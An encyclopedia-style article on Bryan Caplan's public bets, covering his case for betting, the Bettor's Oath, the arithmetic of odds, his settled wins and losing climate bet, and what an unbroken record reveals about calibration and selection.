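# Bryan Caplan's public bets and forecasting record

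## Why Caplan bets and how his bets are made

Bryan Caplan is a professor of economics at George Mason University whose books include *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, *The Case Against Education* and *Open Borders*. He wrote for EconLog, a blog on the economics website Econlib, from 2005 to 2022, according to his *About the Blog*. He then moved to his own blog, Bet On It.

Caplan's public bets are wagers with published parties, terms and results, made more to settle disagreements than to earn money. Caplan (2010) posted a list of them going back to 2007 on EconLog, compiled by a University of Chicago student. In January 2007 he bet $20 at even odds that France, Germany and Italy would keep the euro through 2010. In July he bet $200 against $1 that Ron Paul, a libertarian congressman, would not be the next president. In January 2020 he announced on Econlib that anyone could now read the list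 as a wiki, which he updates whenever he makes a bet or an old one comes due. By early 2023 he counted 23 wins and no losses.

### The case for betting

Caplan objects to the way people argue in public. In *What's Libertarian About Betting?*, a post on his new blog, Bet On It, he writes that advocates predict awful things if the government does nothing and splendid things if it listens to them. He has never heard a hawk defend an invasion of Libya by saying it would cut the risk of disaster from 54% to 52%. Claims this sweeping and vague are hard to prove wrong. In *Bet On It*, the blog's opening post, the first merit of betting he lists is that it turns "vague verbiage" into something precise.

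His case then rests on a claim about sincerity and a claim about skill, and they need different evidence.

The sincerity claim is that people drop or soften a statement when someone asks them to back it with money. Caplan argued for it on Econlib (2013), where he called betting "the gold standard of belief revelation". He thought people keep their opinions in separate compartments, so the way to learn what someone believes about a question is to press for a bet on it. In *Bets and Beliefs*, on Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok described a bet as a tax on bullshit, which reduces the supply as other taxes do. He thought small sums were enough to change what people say, but granted that a bet can mislead. For example, the economics blogger Noah Smith had once arranged two bets so that he could not lose, while each of his opponents thought him an idiot for betting.

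Tyler Cowen, Caplan's colleague at George Mason and Tabarrok's co-blogger, was not persuaded. He thought small personal bets resembled loyalty to a sports team, and that people reveal more by whom they marry and how they spend their time and money. He also feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan partly conceded this in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, writing that the duty does tax thinking out loud, at least for people who then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

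In *What a Bet Shows*, a 2017 Econlib post, Caplan agrees that one bet reveals little about skill. Someone who gives 1000:1 odds and loses may only have been foolish about the odds. He compares a bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player sometimes wins, and a betting record to a tennis ranking, which nobody keeps for long through luck. At the time, he had won 14 out of 14 bets.

The comparison works only if the player cannot avoid opponents, and Caplan addresses this with a pledge, the Bettor's Oath. He wrote it in May 2012, after he had started watching *Game of Thrones*, and modeled it on the Night's Watch vow in the series. Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012) requires him, when challenged, to bet on his words, refine them or recant. He must assign probabilities when asked and state any reservations when he makes the bet. If he loses, he must admit defeat, pay promptly and never protest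 that he was "really right". If he wins, he must not shame the loser. The last line gives a 3% chance that something in the oath is wrong.

The economist Bob Murphy had lost a bet on inflation, and onlookers were enjoying his loss. In December 2012, Caplan, who had his own inflation bet pending with Murphy, defended him on Econlib by quoting the oath's clause about losers. He also praised Murphy for not claiming to have been right after all.

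### How a bet is made

Caplan's bets often start from someone else's vague or alarming statement. The first step is to find a measurable stand-in for it, which can take most of the effort. Murphy believed that Ron Paul would leave a lasting political legacy. In the exchange published as *Caplan v. Murphy on Paul*, Caplan proposed counting the members of Congress who, twenty years later, openly called themselves followers of Paul. Caplan would win if there were four or fewer. Murphy replied that this is hard to measure objectively, and asked whether Paul Ryan, a congressman who handed out Ayn Rand's book, was a follower of Rand.

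Besides the stand-in, the resolution terms, which are the written rules that decide who has won, include a data source, a deadline and, if needed, a judge. Caplan's dispute with the Australian economist John Quiggin about European and American unemployment is typical. Caplan offered to bet that the European average over 2009–2018 would be at least one percentage point above the American one, based on the final figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. For a 2008 bet on whether banks would repay their government rescue, he chose the budget director's 2013 report instead, and would win if it showed a shortfall.

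The two sides then bargain over the terms. In *Betting with Bryan Caplan*, Quiggin (2009) wanted to count prisoners as unemployed, which he estimated would add about 1.5 percentage points to the American unemployment rate but only 0.2 to the European rate. He also asked for a margin of 2.5 points. They settled on a margin of 1.5. In Bet On It's *Quiggin Takes My Euro-Bet*, Caplan put his chance of winning at about 60%, which was high enough for him to go ahead.

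The two bettors can move the threshold or the odds to reach terms they both accept. Caplan's stakes tend to be small. When a reader asked why he did not bet larger sums, part of his answer on Econlib (2010) was that many spouses, perhaps most, disapprove of betting. He publishes the terms before the outcome is known and posts the result when it comes.

### Odds and the break-even probability

Odds are the ratio between the two stakes. Someone who gives 2:1 odds risks two dollars for every dollar they could win. Suppose a bettor risks *a* to win *b*, and wins with probability *p*. On average the bet brings in *pb* and costs (1 − *p*)*a*. It neither gains nor loses when these are equal:

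*pb* = (1 − *p*)*a*, which gives *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A bet's break-even probability is the chance of winning at which the bettor expects neither to gain nor to lose money. At even odds it is one half. For the Ron Paul bet it was 200/201, or about 99.5%, so Caplan had to be nearly certain of winning to expect a profit.

His bet with Ben Haller, an old friend, was less demanding. In May 2017 Haller saw Senator Elizabeth Warren on a television show and predicted on Facebook that she would be elected president in 2020 if she ran. Caplan found this extremely unlikely and gave his reasons on Econlib (2017). There were many possible Democratic candidates and no obvious front-runner, incumbents usually win re-election, and a website that tracks betting markets had Warren at 7.9%. He offered $100 against Haller's $50 that she would not win, and the bet would be void if she didn't run. At those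 stakes, Caplan would profit on average if Warren's chance of winning, given that she ran, was below one third, and Haller would if it was above.

A reader pointed out that the 7.9% included the possibility that Warren would not run, whereas the bet counted only if she did. If she had an even chance of running, the figure rises to 15.8% once she is in the race, and Caplan would still gain about $26 on average. The bet would have favoured Haller only if Warren's chance of running had been below about 24%.

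Other readers asked why Haller had not gone to a bookmaker, where one of them thought he could get 10:1. Haller had said that he liked Caplan's position on betting and was willing to back his own view with money, which is a different aim from finding the best odds. Statistical Modeling's *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* notes that people also bet to make a point or for laughs, so the odds they accept are an imperfect guide to what they believe. Even when a bettor cares only about money, the odds show only the minimum probability he assigns to winning. From Caplan's 2:1 odds, we can infer that he put Warren's chance of losing above two thirds, but not how far above.

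Warren entered the race, and the bet took effect in February 2019. Haller conceded in August 2020, after Warren had won neither the presidential nor the vice-presidential nomination, and Caplan reported the result on Econlib (2020).

### Cowen's objection

Cowen also lost a bet to Caplan, and his opinion of betting did not improve. Under the terms on Econlib (2013), Cowen would immediately owe $10 if American unemployment fell below 5% at any time before 1 September 2033. Otherwise, Caplan would owe $1 on that date. These were the highest stakes Cowen would agree to. Because Caplan risked $1 to win $10, he would break even if the chance of unemployment falling below 5% was 1/11, or about 9%, so Cowen needed to be about 91% sure that it would not.

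Caplan won his bet with Cowen when the unemployment rate fell to 4.9% in January 2016, with more than seventeen years left to run. Writing on Econlib (2016), he explained his win by pointing to the record since 1948, in which unemployment jumps unpredictably and then falls by about a percentage point a year. Unemployment had peaked at 10% around January 2010, so he had expected it to reach 5% by January 2015. It took a year longer. He thought Cowen had taken the headlines too seriously.

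In Marginal Revolution's *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (2016), Cowen agreed to pay and admitted that he had leaned too hard on the unemployment rate. The share of the population in work had recovered much less, and he thought this was the evidence Caplan ought to be facing. He then turned on betting itself. It locks people into positions, he wrote, gets them rooting for an outcome, makes the ending a matter of relative status and leaves the winner in a mood to celebrate. Since he was the only one confessing to any error, he felt that in a funny way he had won. (The oath forbids a loser to say this, but the oath was Caplan's.)

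Caplan replied line by line on Econlib. He took locking people in to mean making them state their positions clearly, and he considered rooting harmless when neither side can make the outcome worse. He argued that a lost bet does not prove a theory wrong but is a reason to trust the theory, and the judgment of the person who held it, somewhat less. He thought pundits who never specify what would count as victory celebrate all the time. In 2017 he returned to the question of status, arguing that the public needs a ranking by accuracy because nobody can listen to more than a fraction of the people who offer opinions.

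Noah Smith mostly sided with Caplan on the economics in Noahpinion's *Yes, the cyclicalists really won the bet* (2016). The baby boomers were retiring, which lowers Cowen's ratio whatever the state of the labour market. Among people of working age, about 75% of the fall in employment had reversed. The remaining quarter, a little over two million people, might or might not reflect the lasting damage Cowen had in mind. The Money Illusion's *Who predicted what, when and why* also backed Caplan's forecast, but shared Cowen's doubts about public bets on the ground that they oversimplify.

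Cowen has a point that this bet could settle little. A single month of 4.9% unemployment ended it, and the odds were good enough for Caplan to accept even if he had thought such a month only 20% likely. The result counts heavily against Cowen's 91% but is weak evidence about the health of the labour market. Still, Cowen could have asked to use the employment ratio in 2013, and the bet exposed his mistake about the measure. His complaint about mood is harder to judge, since both men were arguing from one episode. One reader accused Caplan of gloating, then reread the post and apologised.

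### Simon's refusal

The second difficulty is that some people will not bet at all. The best example predates Caplan's record. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust the world's resources, bet $1,000 on the prices of five metals. Ten years later all five prices, adjusted for inflation, had fallen, and Ehrlich and his partners paid Simon. Legal Planet (2026) notes that Simon would have lost the same bet in some other decades.

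In May 1995 Simon issued a new challenge in the San Francisco Chronicle to bet on any trend in "material human welfare". According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider responded within days, offering to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to get worse over ten years. The full list, in Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, includes higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, less cropland per person, a smaller ocean catch per person, more deaths from AIDS and a wider gap in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

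Simon refused all the bets. He said it was as if he had predicted that athletes would do better at the next Olympics, and his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track or the weather.

In 2013 Caplan called a normal person who refuses to bet "shifty as a weasel". He judges Simon's refusal less harshly. In *Truth Serum*, on Bet On It, he explains that anyone can propose terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them, and that a bet is convincing because both sides agreed beforehand that the measure counts. He finds many of the 15 measures odd for a bet on welfare, such as cropland instead of food production and the wealth gap instead of the income of the poorest. Simon could lose some of these bets because he was right. Vincent Geloso, writing for AIER, gives the example of fish. Simon expected farming to outdo the ocean fisheries, so the ocean catch could fall even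 as people ate more fish, which they did.

Geloso had by then worked out the results with Desrochers and Szurmak. Their paper, *Care to Wager Again?* (2021), found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won most of the bets that could be scored. By the count Caplan reproduces, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call, and Simon would have lost a net $10,000. Simon came out well ahead on the measures he had said he would prefer, except for skin cancer. Life expectancy, for instance, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004.

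Caplan also concludes from the list that the prospect of a bet led a notorious doomsayer to limit himself to 15 mild claims. That fits Caplan's view of sincerity, but two people who picked the trends they were surest of would have written much the same list.

So someone can refuse a bet without being insincere. The economist Eli Dourado argues in *Some points on betting* that observers can still learn something from a refusal. That seems right, but how much they learn depends on whether the proposed measure matches the claim and on what the refuser offers instead. Simon's alternative, which he repeated in *Resources and Population* in March 1996, was to bet a week's or a month's pay on any trend in material human welfare, with his opponent free to choose the trend, the country and the year.

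Schneider objected that Simon had claimed improvement in every measure of "material and environmental welfare" in his Chronicle article, so the ozone layer was a legitimate subject for a bet. He could have added that Simon's standing offer also seemed to cover deaths from AIDS, number 13 on the list that Simon had turned down.

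## The bets he has won and the one he is losing

### The tally

Most of Caplan's bets run for years, so his record grew slowly at first. The Chicago student's 2010 list had ten bets, and only the one about Ron Paul had closed. In *My Complete Bet Inventory*, Caplan asked readers which of the others he was most likely to lose. He was most worried about the bank-rescue bet, because the law had changed so much that he no longer knew what the budget director would have to report in 2013.

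When Caplan posted an updated list in April 2016, he had 9 wins, no losses and 13 bets pending. He announced his 14th win on Econlib in June 2017 and his 17th in early 2018. Later Econlib posts put the count at 19 in March 2019, 20 in January 2020 and 21 that August. He reached 23 in January 2022, according to Econlib's *I Win My Education Bet with David Henderson* (2022), and still had 23 in early 2023. In March 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus wrote in *The Bryan Caplan Collection* that he had made more than 20 public bets and had not lost any. He was still making new bets in April 2026.

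The number of wins depends on what one counts. Caplan counts questions, and he had more than one opponent on several of them, so he has beaten more people than the total suggests. But he also offered up to five $100 bets on the bank rescue, and the list names nobody who accepted. One reader asked in 2016 whether he could win a bet that no one had taken. Another thought the 23rd win was really the 24th.

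At least one opponent seems to have disputed a result. Raphael Franck bet $50 that riots and terrorism would kill 500 or more people in France in the ten years to May 2018. In January 2020, a reader asked a question implying that Franck had claimed the win. Caplan must have counted the bet as a win for himself, since he wrote that month that he had won every bet that had come due. Even if Franck was right, Caplan's record would be only slightly less lopsided.

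### The settled bets

The table shows the best known of the bets that Caplan has won. All but the first were at even odds.

| Opponent | What Caplan bet | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter Block | Ron Paul would not be the next US president | Caplan's $200 against $1 | Barack Obama took office in January 2009 |
| Rabkin | France, Germany and Italy would keep the euro through 2010 | $20 each | All three kept it |
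| Robert Murphy | US consumer prices would not rise 10% or more in any 12 months before January 2016 | $100 each | They never did |
| Tyler Cowen and David Balan | Petrol would cost $3 a gallon or less, in 2008 dollars, in January 2018 | $100 each | $2.555, against a threshold of $3.417 in 2018 dollars |
| John Quiggin | Average EU-15 unemployment would exceed the US average by at least 1.5 points over 2009–2018 | $100 each | Europe 10.3%, US 6.8% |
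| Mark Steyn and David Henderson | No EU member with over 10 million people would officially withdraw before 2020 | $100 each | Britain left 30 days after the deadline |
| David Henderson | The share of Americans aged 18–24 in four-year colleges would fall by no more than a tenth from 2009 to 2019 | $100 each | It rose from 29.6% to 30.4% |

The Ron Paul bet was close to a joke. Caplan (2009) claimed his dollar from Block on inauguration day and said he would rather have lost. A reader told him he could have had better odds on Intrade, a betting exchange. Caplan agreed, but said a bet there would have brought him fewer "bloggable bragging rights".

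Murphy made his inflation bet because he expected the large amount of money the Federal Reserve had created after the financial crisis to push up prices. He had already lost a shorter version of the bet to the economist David Henderson, Caplan's co-blogger, and that was the loss onlookers were enjoying in 2012. In *My Inflation Bet* (2016), Murphy wrote on New Year's Day that he was mailing Caplan the cheque. He attributed the result to banks keeping the money on deposit at the Fed, which paid them 0.25% interest, instead of lending it out.

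The petrol bet began on 1 July 2008, though Caplan's inventory wrongly dates it to January. Regular petrol averaged $4.062 a gallon that July. Cowen thought it a mistake to infer future prices from past ones, because if everyone could see that a price was going to fall, traders would already have sold and the price would have fallen. Caplan replied that many things weaken this mechanism, and that after 150 years of the same pattern in resource prices, it was reasonable to expect the pattern to continue. Petrol prices had often spiked and then drifted back to their long-run trend. He offered to bet at the end of his Econlib (2008) post, and Cowen and David Balan accepted in the comments.

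Caplan calculated the result in *I Win My Long-Run Gas Price Bet* (2018). The consumer price index had risen 13.9% since 2008, so $3.00 in 2008 dollars had become about $3.417. The actual price was 25% below that, and Caplan would have won even with no inflation. Balan admitted that he had "extra" lost, because he had expected to win easily as China and other developing countries grew richer and bought more fuel.

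After one year, Quiggin was 1.8 points ahead of the spread in the unemployment bet, by his own estimate. In *My bet with Bryan Caplan* (2010), he put 2009 unemployment in the EU-15, the fifteen countries that belonged to the EU before its 2004 enlargement, at 0.3 points below the American rate. Over the full decade, however, the European rate averaged 3.5 points above the American one. The European figure covered nineteen countries because the EU-15 series was no longer widely available. Caplan acknowledged on Econlib that Quiggin could have held out for adjusted numbers, but Quiggin conceded by email.

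Caplan took the result as slight additional evidence that strict labour regulation causes unemployment. Quiggin, in the reply that Caplan published on Econlib, said he had failed to foresee European austerity and the "bloody-minded incompetence" of Jean-Claude Trichet, who headed the European Central Bank. He had assumed that Europe would manage its economy better than America, and that this would outweigh any difference in labour markets. Both explanations are consistent with high European unemployment in that decade, so the bet doesn't show which is right.

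The college bet came out of a dispute about online education, which many futurists in 2011 expected to take students from traditional colleges. Caplan thinks degrees are valuable mainly because they show employers that a graduate is intelligent, hard-working and willing to conform. He argued that a cheaper and easier substitute would attract lazy and odd people, and that employers would notice.

Caplan would win if the enrolment rate was at least 26.7% in 2019. The rate was 29.6% in 2009, then 28.2%, 30.0% and 28.3% in the next three years. In *Education Bet Update*, he warned that he would lose if current trends continued (a straight line through the 2009 and 2012 figures would have reached about 25.3% by 2019), but the rate recovered.

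Caplan had misremembered the end date, so Henderson was the first to notice that Caplan had won. Henderson (2022) wrote that he had lost "spectacularly". In the comments on Caplan's post, he estimated that his original chance of winning was about 35%, which meant an expected loss of $30 at even odds, and said that he enjoys betting on things he knows about. Both men thought the pandemic might have changed the result if the bet had used 2021 data. Caplan repeated the bet with other people, including a student, Samuel Knoche, who wins if the 2025 rate is 26.6% or less. In 2022 Caplan thought he was "probably still safe".

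### The EU bet

Caplan came much closer to losing his bet on the European Union. In his book *America Alone*, the conservative writer Mark Steyn reported that the US National Intelligence Council expected the EU to collapse by 2020, and called this "a rather cautious estimate". Caplan found the claim absurd, and in April 2008 he offered to bet $100 at even odds that no member with more than 10 million people in 2007 would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. The bet covered thirteen countries, including Britain, Germany and Hungary. Steyn and Henderson both accepted.

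A week before Britain's referendum in June 2016, Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that a vote to leave would not be enough for him to lose the bet. He would concede if the EU removed Britain from its list of members or if the British government officially announced a unilateral withdrawal, and he offered to accept an arbiter if anyone objected. One reader thought the bet should depend on Article 50, the treaty clause under which a country gives notice that it intends to leave.

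Britain voted to leave, and Steyn seemed to declare victory. Caplan (2016) replied, "I now think he will win", but added that the terms were not yet met. He would pay once Parliament voted for unilateral exit or the EU removed Britain. Several friends advised him to concede, but he refused. In March 2019, when Britain was due to leave, he warned readers that he might soon lose a bet for the first time. The government then postponed the departure more than once.

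Britain was still in the EU on 1 January 2020, and Caplan claimed his 20th win in Econlib's *I Win My EU Bet* (2020). Britain left on 31 January, as Bourne (2020) reported that day in *With Brexit, Britain is finally at the wheel of its own destiny*. Caplan wrote that he had "clearly got lucky". He thought he had first been unlucky, because the prime minister, David Cameron, need not have called a referendum, and then lucky three times in a row. He admitted that he had spent far too much of the previous two years wondering whether he could save his perfect record.

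Steyn conceded on 6 January in a column that Caplan later quoted at length. He agreed that Britain had not officially withdrawn and said Caplan had won the $100 "fair and square". Steyn had taken the bet to be about whether popular hostility to the EU would find political expression by 2020, which it did. But he thought Caplan had been "savvier" because he had also expected a long series of obstacles after any vote to leave. That is generous, because although Caplan chose the words "officially withdraws" with that kind of delay in mind, he still thought in 2016 that he would lose.

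Some readers called the win a draw in spirit, because the EU's second-largest economy was leaving, the voters had decided the matter years earlier, and Caplan won only because politicians took so long to carry out the decision. His own clarifications slightly strengthen this view. Parliament authorised the Article 50 notice in March 2017 and the government sent it that month, which came close to the events Caplan had said in 2016 would make him pay. But the original terms required an actual withdrawal, and a country that has given notice remains a member until it leaves.

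Other readers thought a draw was ridiculous, because Steyn had predicted that the whole EU would collapse. Counting a single departure as a collapse was already very generous to him. If Britain had left a month earlier, Steyn would have been the one winning on a technicality, collecting $100 while the EU carried on with 27 members.

The second reading seems right about Steyn, whose claim was nowhere near true. It doesn't fit Henderson, who had made no extreme predictions about the EU and took the bet because he thought Caplan had offered Steyn terms that were too generous. Caplan was clearly right that the EU would not collapse, but his forecast that no large country would leave by 2020 was very nearly wrong.

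### The climate bet

Caplan is losing one bet, a climate bet with Yoram Bauman, an economist and stand-up comedian. He made it in June 2014, after The Economist reported that the Earth's surface had warmed by only 0.04°C a decade between 1998 and 2013, compared with 0.18°C in the 1990s, even though carbon dioxide emissions kept rising.

In *Bauman Climate Bet Bleg*, Caplan said he was not qualified to judge the research that tried to explain this pause, but the experts' reaction to it made him suspicious. They hadn't widely predicted the pause. Some had then played it down, disputed the data or pointed to other measures, such as the number of very hot days, and the explanations had come only afterwards. Caplan gives little weight to after-the-fact explanations on any subject. Since the experts claimed knowledge and he claimed ignorance, he thought the odds should favour him, and on Twitter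 he offered to bet at 2:1 that the pause would last another 15 years.

He had good reason to be cautious because, according to the article he was quoting, most temperature records left out the Arctic, which was warming faster than anywhere else. When two researchers filled the gap with satellite data, they found warming of 0.12°C a decade, so much of the pause may have come from missing measurements.

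Bauman gave him better odds than he had asked for, $1,000 against Caplan's $333.33. Bauman also suggested doubling the stakes every year until someone gave in, but Caplan declined. Alex Tabarrok joined in at 5:1, with $200 against another $1,000. The bet uses land and ocean temperatures from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. Caplan wins if the 2015–2029 average is no more than 0.05°C above the 2000–2014 average.

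At 3:1 his break-even probability was 333.33/1,333.33, or 25%. He stated his reservation in advance, as his oath requires: "I expect to lose this bet. I would not make it at even odds." So he must have put his chance of winning between 25% and 50%. He said he was betting because climate experts know less than they think.

The final terms were harder on Caplan than they look, because he would have lost even if warming had continued at 0.04°C a decade, the slow rate that had first impressed him. The middle years of the two periods, 2007 and 2022, are 15 years apart, so at that rate the second average would have been 0.06°C higher than the first. When Caplan (2014) announced the deal, a reader pointed out that he had seemed to be offering a limit of 0.05°C *per decade*, or 0.075°C over 15 years.

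It sped up. In 2018 Caplan said that they were only a few years into a 15-year bet and that he wouldn't start fretting until 2025 or so. By the end of 2025, eleven of the fifteen years were in. NOAA measures temperature against the twentieth-century average, and on that scale the 2000–2014 average was 0.63°C, so the finish line is 0.68°C. The first eleven years of the bet averaged 1.01°C. For the full period to come in at the finish line, the average *x* of the last four years must satisfy

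11 × 1.01 + 4*x* = 15 × 0.68, which gives *x* ≈ −0.23°C.

Unrounded figures give about −0.25°C. For Caplan to win, the years 2026 to 2029 would have to be colder than a typical twentieth-century year and about 1.24°C colder than the previous eleven years. A year earlier, when the first ten years had averaged 1.00°C, he needed the last five to average only about 0.05°C above the twentieth-century average.

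Caplan took the bet at 3:1 and said he expected to lose it, so a loss alone would not count for much against his judgment. The size of the miss counts more against him, because he was betting that the experts were overconfident. In 2007 the United Nations' climate panel projected warming of about 0.2°C a decade. At that rate, the first eleven years of the bet would have been about 0.26°C warmer than 2000–2014, but they were 0.38°C warmer.

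## What an unbroken record does and does not show

### The arithmetic

If Caplan's 23 bets were independent and he had the same chance *p* of winning each one, his chance of winning them all was *p*²³.

| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning all 23 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 8.4 million |
| 80% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 97% | 50% |

If each bet had been a coin flip, luck could not plausibly explain Caplan's unbroken record. But someone who bet only on near-certainties could easily have the same record, and the number of wins alone doesn't show how likely the bets were to win.

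Six of the 23 bets were not at even odds, but this hardly changes the result. To break even on average, Caplan needed a more than 50% chance of winning in four of the six and a less than 50% chance in the other two. If his chance of winning each bet had equalled its break-even probability, he would have won all 23 about once in 8.6 million tries.

The overlap between the bets matters more. Caplan's (2016) inventory includes a bet of $100 against $3, made in May 2013, that inflation would not go above 5% before the end of 2015. His bet with Murphy, which had a 10% threshold, was still running, so if he won the new bet he could hardly lose the old one. He also had two bets on falling unemployment that depended on the same recovery. His 23 wins are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than 23 independent wins would be.

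Winning near-certain bets at even odds still takes skill, because someone has to take the other side. A $100 bet at even odds with a 95% chance of winning earns $90 on average. An opponent who cares about the money should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 50%, when it is really 5%. Caplan has to find people who are this wrong and get them to agree to terms. At least one opponent wasn't, though: Henderson took the college bet knowing that he would probably lose.

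### Sumner's explanation and Caplan's

Scott Sumner, a monetary economist who blogged alongside Caplan, argued on Econlib in 2016 that Caplan almost always takes the side a betting market would take if one existed. Sumner thought Caplan's opponents become too attached to their own theories and forget that they are nothing special. He usually agreed with Caplan as soon as he heard about a new bet. In the comments, he said there was "nothing very impressive" about Caplan's success, since his opponents had made foolish bets or given foolish odds.

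Sumner was more generous in January 2020, when Caplan had 20 wins. He wrote on Econlib that he would have expected about 16, because Caplan had taken the more rational side, and he called winning all 20 "truly extraordinary". Such a record would indeed be rare, since a bettor who expects to win 16 of 20 independent bets has at most a 1.2% chance of winning them all. Sumner also answered the suspicion that Caplan is just the lucky one among many bettors. Very few public intellectuals have published 20 bets, whereas America has tens of millions of investors, so a few dozen of them will have astonishing results by chance.

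Sumner credited the wins on inflation and unemployment to a correct model of the economy. In this model, unemployment jumps in a recession because wages are slow to adjust, and then falls back. Recessions are also unpredictable, so the best forecast for any two years is that there won't be one. (It is Sumner's own model, so his praise for it is not independent evidence.)

In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan denied that he follows the consensus, which he considers "innumerate and paranoid" on interesting questions. He also found the betting-market explanation circular, because it doesn't explain how he estimates a market's odds when no market exists. He gave most of the credit to two habits. He takes the "outside view", starting from long-run averages and presuming that the latest news is a distraction, and he looks for people who mean their exaggerations literally. When the columnist John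 Podhoretz wrote that the Iran nuclear deal "effectively ensures" that Iran would have nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles in ten years, Caplan tried unsuccessfully to get him to bet.

The two accounts are closer than Caplan suggests, since sensible bettors in a market would also start from long-run averages. And when a market did exist, he sometimes relied on its odds. In February 2016 he bet against Ted Cruz winning the Republican nomination and against Hillary Clinton becoming president. He wrote on Econlib that he made these bets because betting markets are more accurate than the people he eats lunch with.

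One win doesn't fit Sumner's account well. Before Donald Trump took office, Caplan bet $350 against $100 that Trump would serve his full term, which made sense only if he was at least about 78% sure. By early 2018 he had discovered a betting market on the same question, which had opened at roughly even odds. If the chance had been 50%, his bet would have lost $125 on average. He could have bet more in the market at much better odds, but he explained on Econlib (2021) that he hadn't because he was disturbed to find its odds so much against him and didn't know how to place a bet there.

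### Choosing bets and opponents

The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote about the 23 wins on the blog Statistical Modeling and thought even 21 would have been impressive. If each bet had an even chance, 21 or more wins would occur in about one in 30,000 sets of 23 bets. Gelman thinks Caplan's trick is choosing which bets to make. As he describes it, people come to Caplan with strong, unrealistic opinions, and Caplan turns these into bets, waiting until he is almost certain to win.

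Caplan's record reflects a selection effect because the bets he makes are not a fair sample of the questions someone might ask him. Richard Hanania, a political writer, raised this in a comment on Sumner's post. He said he would be impressed by even-odds wins against a market or an expert consensus, but less so if Caplan was searching the internet for the dumbest predictions. Caplan, he said, might just have "a particularly good BS detector". Sumner agreed that a smart bettor would win all 20 bets much more often than once in a million tries.

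Gelman also noted that we hear about some bets and not others. One of his readers added that Caplan has never said how many bets he turned down. If he refused a hundred offers because he was unsure, his record shows that he knows when he is unsure, which is valuable but different from knowing the answers. The Bettor's Oath deals with only part of this problem, because it makes him answer for his own statements but still lets him keep quiet about a hard question.

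Small stakes may help him find opponents. Another of Gelman's readers thought Caplan bets so little to keep people from declining, and doubted that anyone would risk even $1,000 on France leaving the euro. At $20 or $100, people can accept a likely loss to make a statement.

Some selection effects, however, make Caplan's bets harder to win. Gelman pointed out that a person who agrees to bet with you may know something you don't. Bargaining can also leave Caplan with a harder bet than one on the original claim. Steyn predicted that the EU would collapse, for example, but the bet was on whether one large member would leave.

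Cowen's tougher question is why Caplan doesn't own a successful hedge fund if he is so foresighted. Caplan answered on Econlib (2021) with an example. Suppose he expects unemployment to fall to 4% and the stock market expects it too. Share prices then already reflect the fall, so he can't profit by buying shares, but he can still profit by betting against someone who disagrees with him. That is a good reply, but it limits what his wins can show. As one reader said, if Caplan only knows what the market knows, then winning the bet means finding a sucker. His record is evidence that he is more reliable than the people he bets against, but it is little evidence of whether he could beat a market.

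### Wins and calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match results. If he is well calibrated, about 80% of the things he calls 80% likely will happen. A count of wins can't measure calibration, because a bettor who accepts even odds may think he has a 70% chance of winning or a 95% chance.

What Caplan's 23 wins without a loss show depends on how confident he was in each bet. If he thought he had a 95% chance each time, he should have expected about one loss, so having none is unremarkable. If he thought he had a 70% chance, he should have expected about seven losses, and the chance of having none was about 1 in 3,700. A perfect record would then suggest that he was badly underconfident. He put his chance of winning against Quiggin at about 60%, but a well-calibrated forecaster should expect to lose about four in ten bets made at that confidence.

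To check his calibration, Caplan would have to state probabilities, including middling ones. Someone who forecasts only near-certainties never shows whether the things he calls 60% likely happen less often than those he calls 80% likely. Caplan would also need to make many forecasts. With only 23 forecasts at 70%, the share that came true would typically miss 70% by about ten points by chance alone. In 2021 a reader suggested that Caplan publish 50 or 100 predictions for the year with a probability for each, as the blogger Scott Alexander had done, and score them the year after. He wouldn't need anyone to bet against him, and the reader thought his real stake was his reputation anyway.

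An invented example shows how misleading a count of wins can be. Anna and Ben each make ten bets. Anna backs favourites, risking $90 each time to win $10, and wins all ten, for a profit of $100. Ben backs outsiders, risking $20 to win $80, because he thinks that events his opponents call 20% likely are really 40% likely. He wins four and loses six, which brings in $320 and costs $120, for a profit of $200. Anna is 10–0 and Ben is 4–6, but Ben made twice as much while risking far less, and his 40% turned out right. Anna's opponents already gave her a 90% chance, so they learned little from losing. (Ten bets each would be too few to settle which of them is better, but the win count points firmly to the wrong person.)

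Caplan's unemployment bet with Cowen was the kind Ben makes, since Caplan needed only a 9% chance of winning to break even. Most of his bets were not, and readers have objected that he must be passing up good ones. In 2016, one compared him to a basketball player who rarely misses because he turns down shots he should take. When Caplan (2016) announced three more wins after that year's election, another reader said that someone who wins all his bets has probably passed up many he could have won. A $100 bet at even odds with a 70% chance of winning has an expected profit of $40, but it also has a 30% chance of ending a perfect record.

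The objection seems right if the aim is to make money or to show how much Caplan knows. A reader who defended him thought the aim was to draw attention to people who are too sure of themselves, and a win count is a reasonable measure for that purpose. The count then measures his opponents' overconfidence as much as his own accuracy. He also hasn't always protected his record, since he took the climate bet expecting to lose.

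### Bets against change

By a rough sorting, Caplan bet in 13 of the 23 settled bets that some unusual event would not happen. For example, he bet that Ebola would kill fewer than 300 people in the United States by 2018, that America would have no recession in 2016 or 2017, and that the Libertarian candidate Gary Johnson would get less than 5% of the vote. In five more, he bet that a long-run pattern would hold, such as petrol prices falling back after a spike or the Republicans regaining part of the federal government after a bad defeat.

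Betting on the status quo is sensible because most dramatic predictions fail, but it is a weak test of whether a forecaster can spot the ones that will come true. A forecaster who can see a sudden change coming and one who always says "no change" will have identical records as long as nothing much changes. A reader who had worked at a hedge fund warned that bets on the status quo earn steady returns until one loss erases them. Caplan faces less of this risk because he usually bets at even odds. Based on the stakes he has published, he has won roughly $1,500 and can lose only $333 on the climate bet.

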